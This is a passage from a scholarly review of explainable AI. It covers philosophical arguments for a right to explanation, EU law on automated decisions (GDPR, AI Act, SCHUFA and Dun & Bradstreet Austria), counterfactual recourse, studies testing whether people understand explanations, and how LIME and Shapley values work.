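None of these arguments requires the decision to come from a machine. Vredenburgh discusses Josef K., the defendant in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him, though no computer is involved. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen (2022) defend a "symmetry thesis", according to which automated decisions are not special as such. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient and tells him that he has heart problems and needs surgery, without explaining further. The patient has as much reason to complain as he would if a program had sent the message. People also choose to use each program, so the patient always has somebody to ask.

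Jongepier and Keymolen base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to make plans and act on them for reasons of one's own. This ability requires knowledge. For example, a patient who doesn't know what an operation involves or why he needs it cannot really decide to have it, and withholding the reasons wrongs him in much the same way as a lie would. Leaving people ignorant wrongs them only if the knowledge matters to their central beliefs or goals and some person or institution is responsible for their access to it. A neighbour who doesn't mention that a roundabout is closed, for instance, violates no right.

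The patient is entitled to the reasons for the decision, not a technical account of its causes. He can ask why the doctor recommends surgery and, if she used a tool, why she relied on it in his case. The doctor herself should be able to answer the second question, but the tool's track record may be enough of an answer. "It has been right for nine in ten patients like you" is a reason to rely on a tool, and a doctor can give it without knowing how the tool works.

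The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham distinguish two purposes of giving people information about systems that affect them. One is to support practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values. Someone has a claim to information for this purpose if a system has restricted what she can do in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or reduce the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and is supposed to judge things for which she is responsible. Their example is Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, who lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check wrongly linked her to a drug charge against an Illinois woman of the same name. Once Taylor knew how such checks worked, she could warn the next employer.

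Cognitive agency is the ability to form one's own view of one's situation. People can claim an explanation on this basis whenever the stakes are high, even if nothing can change the outcome. Arroyo learned the reason for the refusal too late for it to help her, but she still had an interest in knowing that an old charge had determined the program's result and that her son's condition had not been taken into account.

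Rubel and colleagues apply the distinction to Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced with the help of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps secret. They think the court respected his cognitive agency because the judge gave reasons for the sentence, but that he was also owed further information that he might have used to challenge it. If they are right, a decision-maker can meet part of her duty with a justification alone, provided the stated reasons really led to the decision. If the score influenced the judge more than those reasons suggest, Loomis was left with a mistaken view of how the court reached its decision.

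### Consideration and the duty to give reasons

In all these arguments, the decision subject is wronged because of what she does not know. David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argued in 2023 that she can instead be wronged by how the decision-maker treats her. They hold that decision-makers owe the people they decide about due consideration, both in what they believe about a person and in how they act on that belief, and that relying on an opaque tool can violate this duty.

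If a parole board follows a risk score without knowing which facts about the prisoner produced it, the board cannot tell whether those facts are good reasons to keep him in prison, so it has not properly considered his case. Sending him a printed explanation of the score afterwards would not change that. A board that understood the score and weighed it sensibly would have properly considered his case, even if he never asked for an explanation.

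This closes the gap in the argument from Arroyo's case, because the company behind CrimSAFE could have informed her but could not have considered her application on the manager's behalf. But careful consideration can lead to worse decisions. A prisoner who is not dangerous might prefer an accurate score to a board that reads his file attentively and gets it wrong. Grant and colleagues treat the duty as a weighty reason against opaque tools, so on their view a large gain in accuracy could outweigh it.

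*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) identifies four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the agency of both sides, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Decisions improve because an official who knows she will have to state her reasons works more slowly and carefully, and looks for a decision she can defend. Requiring an explanation from a program does not improve its output in this way if the program generates the explanation afterwards.

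Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that explanations generated for lay people largely fail to serve the first three purposes. They serve the fourth very well, which is dangerous because people may accept a decision on the strength of a fluent but inaccurate explanation. The argument applies most strongly to tools that replace the official. If an official decides and writes the reasons herself, the duty to give reasons still makes her more careful. If she copies them from the tool, the decision gains authority even though she hasn't taken that extra care.

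### Counterfactual explanations as a route to a better outcome

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of decisions that affect them, to help them understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could change to get a different result next time. Companies can produce these explanations with little effort and without revealing how their tools work, and most people find them easy to follow.

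Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano gave the third aim a philosophical basis in 2020. They use the term "recourse" for the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision. People plan years ahead, and a setback in one plan can ruin others. An applicant who cannot get a loan may have to give up a course, and with it the career she was preparing for. If she can count on being able to reverse such decisions, she can make long-term plans with some confidence, even if she never has to reverse one.

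Whether a counterfactual provides recourse depends on who receives it. Suppose a lending tool recommends loans for applicants who score at least 60 points, and Ana and Ben both score 52. Each change below would add at least eight points.

| Change | Time it would take Ana | Time it would take Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Repay €2,000 of other debt | 4 months | 20 months |
| Earn €400 more a month | 18 months | 6 months |
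| Move to another postcode | 2 months | impossible, because he cares for his father |

Many methods report only the change that is smallest by some technical measure. If that change is the move, the explanation is useless to Ben, although he could qualify in six months in another way. Vaassen therefore recommends offering several realistic options. The move would also not improve Ana's ability to repay, so the bank might not want her to know about it.

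A counterfactual about the tool gives even less assurance when a person makes the final decision. Ben may reach 60 points and the loan officer may still refuse him, or the bank may have replaced the tool by then. He has real recourse only if the bank commits to honouring the advice or the loan officer can tell him what she would want to see.

In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Zeynep Pamuk accepts that a correct counterfactual increases a person's power to get what she wants, but objects that it also increases the power of the government or company over her. The counterfactual contains too little information for her to judge the reasons behind it, so she can only follow it or not, and if she badly needs the outcome, she has no real choice. Whoever designs the method also decides which of many possible changes to mention. If the designers choose what they think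 is best for her, they are being paternalistic, and if they choose by a technical measure, nobody has considered her interests.

Child protection services in several places use tools that estimate the risk of harm to a child at home. Pamuk imagines a tool that tells parents how to keep their child or get the child back. It might advise them to arrive on time for appointments and keep the house clean, or to give up alcohol, get mental health treatment or move house. Parents would probably obey even if the advice made no sense to them, and they could not ask how moving would make the child safer. Most of this burden would fall on poor families, because child protection services investigate them disproportionately.

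Social workers already set conditions of this kind. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a social worker, and that her demands are more likely to make sense to them. Pamuk adds that following the tool's advice makes its predictions more accurate, which makes the tool harder to reform. The first difference is smaller for a decision support tool, because parents can still argue with a person. But if the social worker does not know why the score would fall when the family moved, arguing with her will achieve little. She therefore has a reason to understand the tool's advice before she passes it on.

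It is a weaker reason for withholding the advice. The parents depend on the state mainly because it can take their child, and they would depend on it just as much if it told them nothing. The objection is stronger when people lose something by following the advice. Pamuk discusses a US policy announced in 2025, under which the State Department uses an AI tool to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revokes visas. A student might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had not used two particular phrases. Other students could act on that, but they would be censoring themselves, and they would still not know whether the policy was defensible.

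### Legitimate power and the public

The student's classmates and the country's citizens may also want an account of that policy. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that the powerful owe explanations mainly to them. Computational tools give a few people power over many. For instance, the head of a company that sells a risk tool to courts can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Besides having good aims, those who hold such power must follow proper procedures, which makes it legitimate, and must have a right to hold it. Lazar calls this right authority, and it usually comes from democratic authorisation.

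Both conditions require publicity, meaning that the people who authorise the power can find out whether its holders meet those conditions. Lazar imagines a town that uses a program to appoint 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, she cannot show that she has the right to give that order, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. Citizens are in a similar position when officials use an opaque tool and cannot explain how it contributes to their decisions.

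Lazar's argument depends only on the claim that people cannot hold anyone to standards unless they can find out whether those standards have been met. He also claims that if you cannot tell whether others are treating you as an equal, they are not. That seems too strong, because an employer who keeps salaries secret may still pay two colleagues equally, although both can complain that they cannot check.

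Because the duty is mainly to the community, officials do not have to explain every decision, but they must be able to explain any decision on request, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Explaining the system as a whole is often enough. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse a result, who made the important choices, and on whose authority. The department that bought the tool could supply this information, most of which a social worker could not.

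Pamuk agrees that governments owe the public an explanation, but thinks a system can meet legal and procedural standards and still be unacceptable. In 2020 the UK government cancelled school-leaving exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to assign grades from each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed fixed rules and did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. It still caused a public outcry because it favoured private schools.

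A student at a state school would have learned from a counterfactual that she needed a higher rank in her class. A list of the algorithm's variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not why. According to Pamuk, the most useful information was the government's account of its aims (preventing grade inflation and keeping to past averages) and how they led to the result. People could then trace the harm to particular choices, and two senior officials resigned. Lazar could answer that power also needs a justified aim, so his theory does not require him to approve of the algorithm. He and Pamuk differ more on who sets the standard. She thinks citizens should settle it through political argument and not have to take it from existing law.

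She wants what she calls a system-level justification, which explains why the government chose to predict one thing and not another, how and how well the developers trained the tool, and how the system affects different groups. Counterfactuals and technical disclosures mostly concern why one person got a result and how the tool weighs its inputs. The tool that selected patients for extra care by their predicted cost supports her emphasis. Its racial bias came from the choice to predict cost, and a perfect account of how it calculated that cost would not have justified the choice.

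Disclosing how a tool works may not help the public if officials don't also justify its use. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The county has shared much of its data and methods, and commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias. Other researchers found that its predictions had racial disparities, which staff had offset because they mistrusted the score. Pamuk complains that only experts can follow this debate, and that county officials have not publicly defended their goals and trade-offs to the families affected.

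Even with a good system-level justification, a mother would still not know why a screener sent an investigator to her home. A system that is fair overall can be wrong about her, and she needs an explanation of her own case to contest the decision. So Pamuk's proposal is better as an addition to individual explanations than as a replacement for them.

### Whether some decisions need a human owner

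An explanation might satisfy both the public and the person affected and still not be enough. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that in some cases it is unjust for a machine to decide, even if human experts agree with the decision. Her reasons do not depend on bias, error or a lack of explanations, so better technology would not remove them. When somebody's life or liberty is at stake, she argues, respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to take responsibility for the decision. She bases this on people's shared vulnerability and on the respect they owe one another as persons, an idea she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Besides wanting somebody to answer for mistakes, she argues that people have a responsibility for one another, and that handing it to machines weakens it.

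Having a person make the final decision with a decision support tool does not guarantee that this demand is met, because a person can make a decision without owning it. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who drew a patient's blood because of an alert she doubted, did not regard that decision as hers. A judge who imposes a sentence only because of a score does not own it either. Knowing why the score is high would help her make the decision her own, but she could read the explanation and still impose the sentence without thinking.

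Susienka's argument is hardest to accept where accuracy and human ownership of the decision conflict. If a tool would free more innocent people than judges do, a prisoner might give up the dignity of a human decision for a better chance of release. The argument is more convincing where the tool is only slightly better, or where people can't agree on what the correct decision is, as in sentencing.

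### What European law gives the decision subject

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes close to establishing a right to a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, for decisions that the law authorises, and for explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person affected can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

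Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people ask whether a solely automated decision has been made about them and what it means for them. They can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. Vaassen feared in 2022 that even minimal human involvement in a decision would free a company from the duty to provide this information.

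In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore still applies when a clerk makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. A company that invokes trade secrets must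 submit the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see.

An argument that a second model constructs afterwards, as in the proposal for Justifiable AI, would not satisfy Article 15. It could show that the refusal was reasonable, but the words "actually applied" require a description of how the company used her data.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with people who decide with a tool's help. Vaassen criticised the draft because it required companies to inform the tool's users but not the people affected. The final Act added Article 86, which covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including tools for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and emergency triage, even if the decision is not fully automated. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she considers it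 harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that used the tool for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so a patient with a sepsis flag usually could not rely on Article 86.

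It is now less clear when Article 86 applies. The original date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and appears to keep its original date. But it refers to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the chapter that the amendment delays. Until December 2027, an organisation may therefore argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

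Neither law requires anyone to defend the rule behind a decision, as Vredenburgh would like, or to justify the whole system to the public, as Pamuk would. Both place the duty on the organisation, not on the individual recruiter or loan officer. But the organisation will often have to ask her how much the tool influenced her, and if she cannot say, the organisation will have difficulty explaining the tool's role to the applicant.

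## What makes an explanation adequate, and for whom

The GDPR and the AI Act require explanations to be intelligible, clear or meaningful. But an explanation that an engineer finds clear may mean nothing to a nurse. Many philosophers conclude that we cannot judge an explanation without knowing who needs it and for what. Others think that understanding has standards that don't depend on the audience, so an explanation can suit its audience and still fail to meet them.

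### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such questions usually have an unspoken contrast. Someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why Adam, rather than Eve, ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than a pear. The context also determines which facts are relevant, such as Adam's motives or the state of his stomach.

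A doctor's questions about a sepsis flag work the same way. Suppose the invented tool that flags patients at 60 points gives these scores:

| | Base | Age | Heart rate | Lactate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient now | 10 | 10 | 25 | 30 | 75 |
| The same patient an hour ago | 10 | 10 | 5 | 30 | 55 |
| The patient in the next bed | 10 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 45 |

The heart rate explains why the tool flags the patient now but did not an hour ago, while lactate explains why it flags this patient and not the one in the next bed. A standard attribution would put lactate first whichever question the doctor was asking.

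Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) argues that designers should start from how people explain decisions to each other. Miller's review of research in philosophy and psychology found that people typically ask why one thing happened rather than another, and expect an answer that selects one or two causes, often the unusual ones. Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, points out that two popular attribution methods do not let users choose which alternative the output is compared with. These methods often use the tool's average output, which may not be the comparison the user wants.

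But people do not always ask the question they most need answered. If the doctor asks only why the flag appeared in the last hour, a short answer will include the heart rate and omit lactate. If the patient has had a seizure, the doctor needs to know about lactate, because the seizure may have raised it.

### Whether anything can count as a good explanation

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on which facts could count as relevant, so that even an astrologer's answer could be an explanation. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) agrees that van Fraassen's theory lacks objectivity, but still thinks explanations have to suit their users. Many researchers design explanations that suit only other researchers, even though nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist.

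Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, try to keep this flexibility without giving up objectivity. They define a tool as explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for a particular purpose. That purpose depends on the context of the discussion and may differ from what the audience wants. A doctor who wants only reassurance may therefore get it and still lack an adequate explanation.

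Nyrup and Robinson test the definition on a version of the astrology case. A tool predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the explanation's only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, the position of the stars would be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but say that relatives nearly always also need a true account, and that giving them only a comforting story would be paternalistic. They think people should argue openly about which purposes matter rather than hide the disagreement in a definition of explanation.

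The reply is fair, but it leaves room for abuse. A vendor could choose an undemanding purpose, such as being able to name the tool's main inputs, and then call its tool explainable. This is harder to do when the explanation is for decision-makers, because their duties largely fix the purpose. A doctor has to judge whether the output is right for her patient, whatever purpose the vendor chose.

### What understanding requires of any explanation

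Buijsman proposes a standard that does not depend on the audience's purpose. Following the philosopher James Woodward, he holds that an explanation of an output must contain a general rule relating the tool's inputs to its outputs. The rule must be approximately right about the actual case and about at least one other case with a different output.

Buijsman concludes that a counterfactual explains an output only when it suggests a reasonable rule. He illustrates this with a baseball that breaks a window. Learning that the window would have survived a slower ball seems informative, because we infer that a ball breaks glass above a certain speed. The window would also have survived if the Earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped before reaching it, but this tells most people very little because they do not see the rule behind it. Similarly, an image classifier labelled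 a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. The counterfactual about the red shovel helps only someone who guesses that the classifier associates yellow with bananas.

Attributions do not meet his standard either, because they show which inputs mattered but not how the output depends on them. He still considers them useful. If an attribution shows that a tank detector relies on the sky, the developer knows something is wrong.

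Buijsman also thinks that a rule is usually better when it uses broader concepts. "The picture is mostly yellow" covers more cases than a list of yellow pixels. But a concept can be too broad. If a pigeon has learned to peck at red things, it is more helpful to know that something red made it peck than that something "stimulating" did, if "stimulating" covers anything red, any food or a tickle on the chin.

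A rule that people can grasp often has to simplify. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher compares simplified explanations of opaque tools with idealisations in science. The ideal gas law is strictly false because it ignores the forces between molecules, but it helps people understand gases because those forces usually make little difference. Páez similarly argues that a simpler model can help people understand an opaque tool without being entirely faithful to it. The comparison is reasonable, but physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressure. A doctor also needs to know for which patients a simplified explanation fails, and designers do not always tell her.

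Emily Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) argues that when people use a model to understand the world, the main obstacle is often "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a classifier trained on photographs can add to their understanding even if they cannot follow its steps. Another network relied on a link between faces and sexual orientation for which there was little evidence, and knowing exactly how the network worked would not have supplied that evidence.

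These standards are compatible with the pragmatic view. The doctor's purpose determines whether she needs to know how the flag depends on lactate or how lactate depends on infection. What she learns about that relationship is then either accurate enough for her purpose or not.

### One tool and five recipients

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a tool that predicts whether patients who are unconscious after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. A military hospital in Beijing used it in its daily operations. Its predictions were correct for 88% of patients in validation data that included a second hospital. Eight patients regained consciousness after doctors had scored them so low that their families could legally have withdrawn life support. The tool had predicted recovery for seven of them.

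The tool is an interpretable model that adds up nine weighted inputs, including the patient's age, the cause of the injury and measurements from brain scans. Nyrup and Robinson consider it highly explainable for further research, because researchers can easily compare these inputs with other studies, but only partly explainable to doctors, because doctors need information that is not in the model.

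Suppose a doctor also orders a blood test for an enzyme linked to recovery. Suppose too that 60% of patients with the tool's favourable prediction recover, odds of 1.5 to 1, and that the enzyme test is positive in 80% of patients who recover and 20% of those who do not. If the test and the tool provide independent evidence, a positive result multiplies the odds by four, to 6 to 1, and the chance of recovery rises to about 86%. But if the enzyme comes entirely from the brain activity that the tool already measures, the result adds nothing and the chance remains 60%. To judge which figure is closer to the truth, the doctor has to know what produces the enzyme, and she cannot learn that from the tool's formula.

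Nyrup and Robinson suggest asking who needs an explanation, for what purpose, which inferences that purpose requires, and what information would support them. For this tool, the answers might be:

| Recipient | What they need to do | Information that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Weigh the prediction against other tests and her own examination | The nine inputs and their weights, error rates for similar patients, and other conditions that affect the scan |
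| Patient, through the family | Judge which treatment the patient would have wanted, and question the doctor | The prognosis, how uncertain it is, the main grounds for it, and the tool's part in it |
| Hospital manager | Decide whether to use the tool, and for which decisions | Results in patients like the hospital's own, known limits, and the training that staff need |
| Regulator | Decide which uses to allow, and notice later failures | The intended use, the design and results of the tests, and reports of errors and updates |
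| Developer | Find and correct the causes of errors | The full model, its training data, and the cases it got wrong |

The manager's row is hard to fill. Nyrup and Robinson note that depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty, among other things, can affect activity in a brain network the tool relies on. If these are more common among a new hospital's patients, the tool may do worse there. Neuroscientists do not yet know enough to say whether it would, and no method for explaining the tool could supply that knowledge.

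Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, similarly concludes that the people who deal with a tool for assessing loan applicants each need to know different things. A clerk entering data has to know what goes in each field, whereas an engineer needs to know how the tool's internal variables turn inputs into outputs. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI in Context*, add that many post hoc explanations help engineers more than medical staff. They think staff need an "institutional explanation" of why a tool is reliable, suits its task and fits its setting.

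Some clinicians seem to agree. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that developed its own sepsis tool. Its clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not want the tool to interpret the cause of a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same whatever the cause. But *Explainable AI in healthcare* holds that many people in healthcare want causal explanations, which current methods often cannot provide. The doctor whose patient had a seizure would also need to know about the individual score.

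Recent interviews found a wider range of needs. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors how they would use a tool that recommended drug doses, and five teachers how they would use one that placed students in computer science courses. The participants described 60 actions, which relied on 12 categories of information. Besides checking the output, they said they would talk to a pharmacist, a colleague or a child's caregiver.

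An earlier review, *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023), found only six actions outside the system in the research literature. It also found that no more than two papers mentioned explanations of who was responsible for a model, or what it assumed about its users. The interviews show what people think they would do in an imagined case, not whether the information would improve their decisions. Some of the "actions" people described are only changes of attitude, such as one doctor's comment, "I think I would trust the application more."

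### Setting a tool's aims and deciding cases

A decision-maker may also need to know what the organisation wants the tool to achieve. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) discusses employment offices that use a tool to help decide which job seekers should receive training. Senior officials choose the tool and its aims, such as reducing unemployment among a disadvantaged group. Caseworkers see its recommendations and make the final decisions.

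A caseworker who knows only why the tool gave a job seeker a certain score may still undermine the policy, for example by giving the last training place to the applicant most likely to find work when officials wanted to help people with poorer prospects. Because she sees only her own cases, she may also not notice that her office as a whole is neglecting one group. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers what the officials want to achieve and showing them statistics on decisions across the organisation. The officials also need to know how caseworkers depart from the recommendations.

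Tschiatschek and colleagues support the argument with simulations based on housing data. When simulated decision-makers replaced some recommendations with the correct answers, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, but a measure of unfairness also rose, from 6.65 to 7.99. This is weak evidence about real offices because no people took part and the initial accuracy was worse than chance for the task, which was to sort homes into a cheaper and a more expensive half. The simulations do show that decisions can become more accurate while undermining another of the organisation's aims, in this case fairness.

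The same problem could arise with the tool for unconscious patients. Suppose the hospital sets it to predict recovery whenever there is a reasonable chance, so that few patients who could recover lose treatment. A doctor who does not know this may notice that many favourable predictions are wrong, conclude that the tool is too optimistic, and start to discount them. An explanation of the nine inputs would not correct her. If she knew why the hospital had chosen that setting, she could follow it or argue that it was wrong.

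### Testing whether people understand

Researchers can test whether people understand a tool by asking them to predict its output for a new case, say what change would alter an output, or notice when an output is wrong. A doctor using the sepsis tool might see a patient with 10 points for age, 25 for heart rate and 10 for lactate. Adding the base brings the score to 55, so she should predict no flag and be able to say that five more points for lactate would trigger one. Noticing an error, such as a flag that depends on a seizure, also requires medical knowledge, and is the closest of the three tests to her actual work.

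Tests that ask people to predict a tool's output need a fair baseline. If a tool flags 20 of 100 patients, someone who understands nothing about it can predict "no flag" every time and be right 80 times. A doctor who is right 86 times has improved on that baseline by only 6 correct answers out of a possible 20. When a tool is usually right, people can also predict its output well by guessing the correct diagnosis, without considering how the tool works.

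In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal described an experiment that avoids these problems. They tested five kinds of explanation on two tasks, judging whether film reviews were positive and predicting people's income from census data. The 32 participants, who had taken courses in computer science or statistics, predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, making more than 2,100 predictions in total. Half the model's outputs in the test cases were wrong, so guessing the correct answer did not help.

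Only two types of explanation clearly helped participants. LIME, a feature attribution method, improved predictions about income by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared a case with similar examples helped participants predict how changing the input would affect the output. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

People overestimate how well they understand things. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain in detail how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

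Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021). They showed feature attributions for individual outputs to people without technical training, 40 in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants had to use these to work out how the model behaved in general, and they rated their understanding lower after answering questions that tested it. Buijsman adds that they typically generalised incorrectly from the attributions. His account would predict this, because the attributions did not include a rule.

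But rules do not always work either. Buijsman describes a 2021 experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues with a tool that recommended insulin doses. People who saw a rule, such as that the tool would have advised a normal dose after one unit of alcohol or less, were better than people with no explanation at identifying the factor that mattered, but no better at predicting the tool's advice. The researchers suspected that the rules were too narrow, since each applied to only one decision. People who saw pairs of examples did no better on either test than people with no explanation.

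Later experiments suggest that how much an explanation helps depends heavily on the task. Julien Colin and colleagues tested attributions for image classifiers with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Attributions helped people discover that a classifier was using the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, but did not help them understand why another classifier made mistakes on a wide range of photographs. In 2025 Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues studied explanations that language models write of their own outputs. These helped people predict how a model would summarise altered news stories, but helped much less with medical suggestions.

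Most of these participants were not professionals, and doctors might do better because they can relate the inputs to what they know about patients. The results still give a strong reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that giving people more information can increase their trust in a system whether or not they understand it better.

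### Legal standards for people who use tools

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and any features that help explain its output. Such information is closer to an institutional explanation than to an account of each output.

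Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. Under Article 26, the organisation must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to do this. Melissa Beebe, the nurse, believed she lacked the authority to override a sepsis alert.

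The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for most diagnostic software.

In the US, one condition for exempting software from regulation as a medical device is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This does not give doctors a right to an explanation, because a company can still sell an opaque tool if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a tool that predicted recovery from brain scans would be a device even if every doctor could follow its formula.

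Neither Article 14 nor the US criterion specifies how to check that users understand a tool. Providers could use the tests that researchers have developed. For instance, they could show clinicians realistic cases, some with a missing lactate value or a recent seizure, and record how many clinicians notice that the output is unreliable in those cases.

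## Whether explanations describe the tool truthfully

A clinician can fully understand an explanation and still be wrong about the tool, because the explanation may be false. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Muralidharan and Savulescu want an argument for the decision, which does not have to describe the tool at all. Baum and colleagues want Herbert, the recruiter, to learn why the tool left April off its shortlist, and he can learn that only from a faithful explanation.

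For an opaque tool, the explanation usually comes from a separate method. Two of the best known are LIME and Shapley values.

### How LIME and Shapley values work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It needs no access to the inside of the tool, only the ability to run it. To explain one output, LIME takes four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some inputs removed.
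2. It runs the tool on every copy.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
4. It fits a simple formula, usually a sum over a few inputs, to the tool's outputs, so that errors on heavily weighted copies count most.

The explanation is the set of numbers that the formula assigns to the inputs. If a tool diagnoses flu, for example, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

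LIME can expose serious faults that test accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism and got 94% of test posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

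Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP, a way of applying them to the inputs of a predictive tool. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time and noting how much the output changes when a particular input arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For input *i* out of *n*:

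φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the tool's output when only those inputs are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive attribution meets three conditions: the shares and a base value add up to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share does not fall if the tool changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof does not settle what "missing" means. Every patient has some lactate level, so somebody has to decide whether to replace it with zero, a normal value or the values of other patients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on such assumptions,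 and they want researchers to report them with their results.

### Three correct answers about one flag

Suppose a tool flags any patient who has high lactate or low blood pressure, and the doctor's patient has both. There are at least three ways to explain the flag.

The patient's lactate and blood pressure would each raise the flag alone, so the flag would remain if only one of them were normal.

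To calculate the Shapley values, we count a flag as 1 and no flag as 0. Lactate raises the output from 0 to 1 if we add it first and changes nothing if we add it second, so its value is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½. Blood pressure's value is also ½.

A counterfactual explanation has to change both factors, because the flag disappears only if lactate and blood pressure are both normal.

All three answers are correct, but they suggest different things. The doctor might conclude from the first that the tool ignored both readings, from the second that discounting the lactate would leave only half the case for the flag, and from the third that the tool needed both readings to raise the flag.

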